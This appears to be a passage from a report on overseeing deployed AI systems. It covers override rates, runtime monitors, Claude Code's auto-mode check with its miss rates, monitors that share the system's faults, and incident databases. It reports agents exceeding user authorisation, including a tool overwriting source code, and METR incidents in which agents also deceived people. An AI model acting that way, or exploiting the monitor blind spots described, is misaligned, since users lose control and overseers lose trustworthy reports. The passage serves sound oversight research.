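A manager who looks only at overrides will see a drop from 9% to 2% and may conclude that the assistant has improved. The rate depends on three things:

Override rate = e × r × c

Here e is the share of drafts that are faulty, r is the share that the employee reviews, and c is the share of faulty drafts that the employee catches when reviewing them. Suppose a second reader checks all 400 messages from before the update and finds 14 faulty ones that went out. With the 36 that the employee corrected, that makes 50 faulty drafts, so e is 12.5%. The employee reviewed 90% of messages. If faults were equally common in all of them, 45 of the 50 passed through review and the employee caught 80% of those:

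0.125 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.09

The employee now reviews only a quarter of the messages, so the new rate of 2% means that e × c has to be 0.08, which has several possible explanations. If the manager assumes that supervision has not changed, the manager will wrongly infer that only about 2.8% of drafts are faulty.

| Explanation | Faulty drafts | Corrected | Sent to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's: supervision is unchanged | 11 | 8 | 3 |
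| The employee is as careful as before with the drafts that remain | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| The assistant is no better, and the employee catches only 64% of faults | 50 | 8 | 42 |

The log rules out the manager's explanation because it shows how few messages the employee reviewed. Under both remaining explanations, more than twice as many faulty messages reach customers as before. The approval time favours the last explanation, since the employee now approves drafts in six seconds, while reading a 150-word draft at 240 words a minute takes about 38. However, the employee may have read the drafts earlier in a preview, and routine messages may contain fewer faults than the rest. The company could settle this by having somebody reread a random sample that includes messages sent without review.

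Overrides can also fall because a system performs better. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions in Claude Code dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better performance is a plausible explanation for the drop because Anthropic measured success separately, although it relied on Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

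### Runtime monitors and safety performance indicators

A runtime monitor checks a system's behaviour against stated limits while the system operates and can intervene, whereas a log reveals a problem afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe an AI-controlled drone that must stay within a set area. A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position and takes over if it strays. For the email assistant, a monitor between the outgoing queue and the mail server could hold any message that lacked approval for its exact text. It would have stopped the first nine o'clock batch even though nobody considered the assistant autonomous.

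The same checks can test the assumptions in a safety case. Suppose a safety case claims that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians, and supports this by claiming that the car stays at least a metre away from them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if one car often breaks the one-metre rule, it may have a dirty sensor, but if the whole fleet often breaks the rule, the design or the safety case is probably wrong.

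A measurement like this is a safety performance indicator, a metric with a threshold that is used to test a particular claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes leading indicators, which give early warning, and lagging ones, which count results such as accidents. For the email assistant, the share of approvals that take under ten seconds would be a leading indicator, and the number of wrongly promised refunds would be a lagging one.

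Suppose the safety case claims that an employee reads every message, and the company sets a threshold of 5% for approvals under ten seconds. After the update, the share is 70%. The response should go as follows:

1. The monitor reports the violation, with the software version and the permission involved.
2. An engineer marks the claim about reading as unsupported, along with the claims that depend on it, as after a design change.
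3. The company turns off automatic sending until it has new evidence for those claims or has changed the design.

Companies have to work out much of this procedure themselves. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) notes that the founding research on safety cases that change in service did not explain how to define the monitors, how to link violations to the safety case or how to respond to violations.

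Herd and Heinemann offer a way to calculate the effect on confidence. In a batch of observations, let p be the number that meet the threshold and v the number that violate it. Then:

Belief = p / (p + v + 2)

Disbelief = v / (p + v + 2)

Uncertainty = 2 / (p + v + 2)

With 9 good observations and 1 violation, belief is 0.75 and uncertainty is about 0.17. With 90 and 10, the additional evidence raises belief to about 0.88 and reduces uncertainty to 0.02. The update rule raises confidence in the claim gradually when there are no violations and lowers it immediately when any occur. The method was demonstrated on simulated detection of traffic cones.

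Rising confidence is reasonable only if the monitor can detect violations. An indicator that counts overrides, for example, would stay at zero if the employee had stopped reading. A team that never wrote down a claim about human approval will have no indicator to test it, which is a good reason to include that claim for every system that can act.

### False alarms and missed cases

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the automatic check that replaces a user's approval. A fast filter checks each action that simpler rules have not already allowed, and a slower stage reviews any it flags. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user authorised.

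| Version of the check | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more unauthorised actions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are unauthorised. The full check would catch 83 of them and raise about 400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be real. The fast filter alone would catch about 93 but raise almost 8,500 false alarms. A person who had to review every alarm would probably soon dismiss them out of habit. Anthropic instead has the agent look for another way to do the task, and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

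With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The check missed 11% of dangerous commands in the later experiment with paid testers, but that experiment used different cases, so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether the check improved. Anthropic reports that, in a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, improvements to the check cut its miss rate on deliberately hostile actions from 12% to 7%.

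In most of the 17% that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the history of those changes. A company makes the same kind of mistake when it treats permission to send reminders as permission to send any routine message.

A monitor can also miss harm if it checks only the command and not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a coding agent to run a deployment tool. Claude Code's automatic check allowed the command, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a database update requested by the user also deleted three tables. The paper proposes trying the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and giving the approver a short report of what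 changed. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record, and approval took a median of 3.2 seconds.

Monitoring can also take place after the fact. Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents at work, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, and many of these were deliberate tests. No conversation outside such tests set off the most serious kind of alert. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but does not show how many cases both missed. In October 2026, a staff member from the research organisation METR and another from Redwood Research reported finding new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring after three weeks of testing.

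#### Monitors that share the fault

A monitor adds little if the same fault affects both it and the system it checks. Suppose a system makes a harmful error in 1% of cases and a monitor misses a tenth of those errors. Then 0.1% of cases end in an uncaught error. But if a faulty sensor causes all the errors and also feeds the monitor, the monitor may miss every one, which would raise the rate of uncaught errors to 1%.

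Conventional software can check whether a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre is safe, but it has to know where the other cars and pedestrians are. If it gets this information from the AI system that planned the manoeuvre, it will miss any pedestrian that the AI system missed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a central difficulty for self-driving cars. A separate, simpler collision detector helps, although it does not cover every hazard and may trigger unnecessary braking.

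Office software can have the same weakness. If the email monitor checks only for the mark "approved", and an update sets that mark automatically, the monitor will pass every message. It should instead check the record that the "send" button creates. Anthropic tries to keep its check independent by hiding the agent's explanations from it, so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence the result. However, the check also runs on a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots.

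### Changes that no single component shows

A system can stop including any human decision even though each of its components passes its checks. Suppose a shop's agent requests a refund from a payment company's agent, which then instructs a third agent at a bank. Each agent logs a valid request from an authorised caller, so all three companies report that every action was authorised. They can see that no person approved the refund only by combining their logs.

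Claude Code has a small version of this problem. One agent can delegate work to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message. The task then looks fully authorised, even if the user didn't ask for it. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still possible to tell that an agent chose it, and checks the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results.

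Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from its customers' products into one session. It estimates that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and considers these figures upper limits. The figures cover single calls, so they don't measure how many complete workflows ran without a human decision.

To detect a change in the whole, companies would need measurements that no component can produce alone:

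- the share of workflows in which no person made a specific decision between the trigger and the first consequential action;
- new pairs of components that exchange data, since each may be a link that the original diagram lacks;
- combined totals, such as the money that all agents together pay out in an hour;
- how much activity consists of agents responding to one another.

The last of these would have been informative during the flash crash, when high-frequency traders passed thousands of contracts among themselves while their holdings barely changed. If Puelma Touzel's model of coordination is right, a platform should also track how it pairs agents and whether they settle into lasting roles. A platform may have many interactions to track. In one OpenAI incident in July 2026, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to TechSpot's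 *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

All of these measurements require a workflow identifier that stays the same from one company to the next, and someone to collect the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. That works for a platform, but the shop, the payment company and the bank may have no common operator, so they would have to agree on one.

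### Inventories of agents and permissions

A company also needs an inventory of the systems it should monitor. The inventory should list every system that can act, including those sold as assistants or schedulers, along with each system's owner, version, tools, connections, optional settings and standing permissions. Each permission should have a date, a purpose and preferably an expiry date. In the example of the invented log, the inventory would have shown that the permission used to send 300 messages was meant for appointment reminders.

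Such a list goes out of date quickly. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. For 43% of users, the rule was broad enough to cover a whole programming language, such as Python. An inventory based on the product's original settings, which required approval for every command, would have been wrong about many of these users. Companies therefore have to read the settings from the running systems and compare them with the logs, because, as Zhao notes, only a record of an agent's operation shows which of the actions allowed by its configuration it took.

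Published documents are a poor substitute for observing systems in service. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents.

| Feature | Sources that described it clearly, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of its actions | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| Whether an independent check judges its work | 4 |
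| How to repair a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge it | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose sources for their detail, so typical documents may contain even less. The figures measure what developers publish, so some systems may have controls that their documents do not mention. Still, a company that relies on such documents will usually learn that an agent keeps a log, but not where a person can intervene.

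### Incident databases and reporting

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public database of cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It contained 44 incidents by May 2026, according to Mint. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models. The other two were anonymous company submissions. The database excludes tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. A model scores each incident for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent did both to some degree.

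The count is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because METR selected the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise depends on what companies disclose. METR's criteria would also exclude most unplanned autonomy. The scheduled email assistant, for example, did not defy anyone, because an employee had switched on the setting. A database for such cases would have to record whether a system took a consequential action without a person deciding on it, and whether anyone had assessed that possibility.

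Other AI incident databases rely largely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs, system versions or tool permissions. Ezell and colleagues want reports to include the system version and basic information about its tools, with sensitive logs available to investigators on request. For the worst incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations, with access to the models and training data, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

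In healthcare, the University of York's *Autonomous incidents* describes a project to prepare for failures. Researchers are working with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, on a hypothetical failure in medical imaging, such as a system that misses diagnoses in many patients. They plan to identify the warning signs that hospitals should report, simulate an investigation, and work out what data and skills each organisation would need. So far they have mainly studied types of incident and their precursors, so the project does not yet offer evidence that such a reporting system works.

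Aviation has more experience. Airlines report incidents even when nobody is hurt, and regulators can order repairs across a whole fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the planes keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But the reports have to include the relevant facts, and the Lion Air crew who flew the 737 MAX the night before it crashed did not report using the cutout switches.
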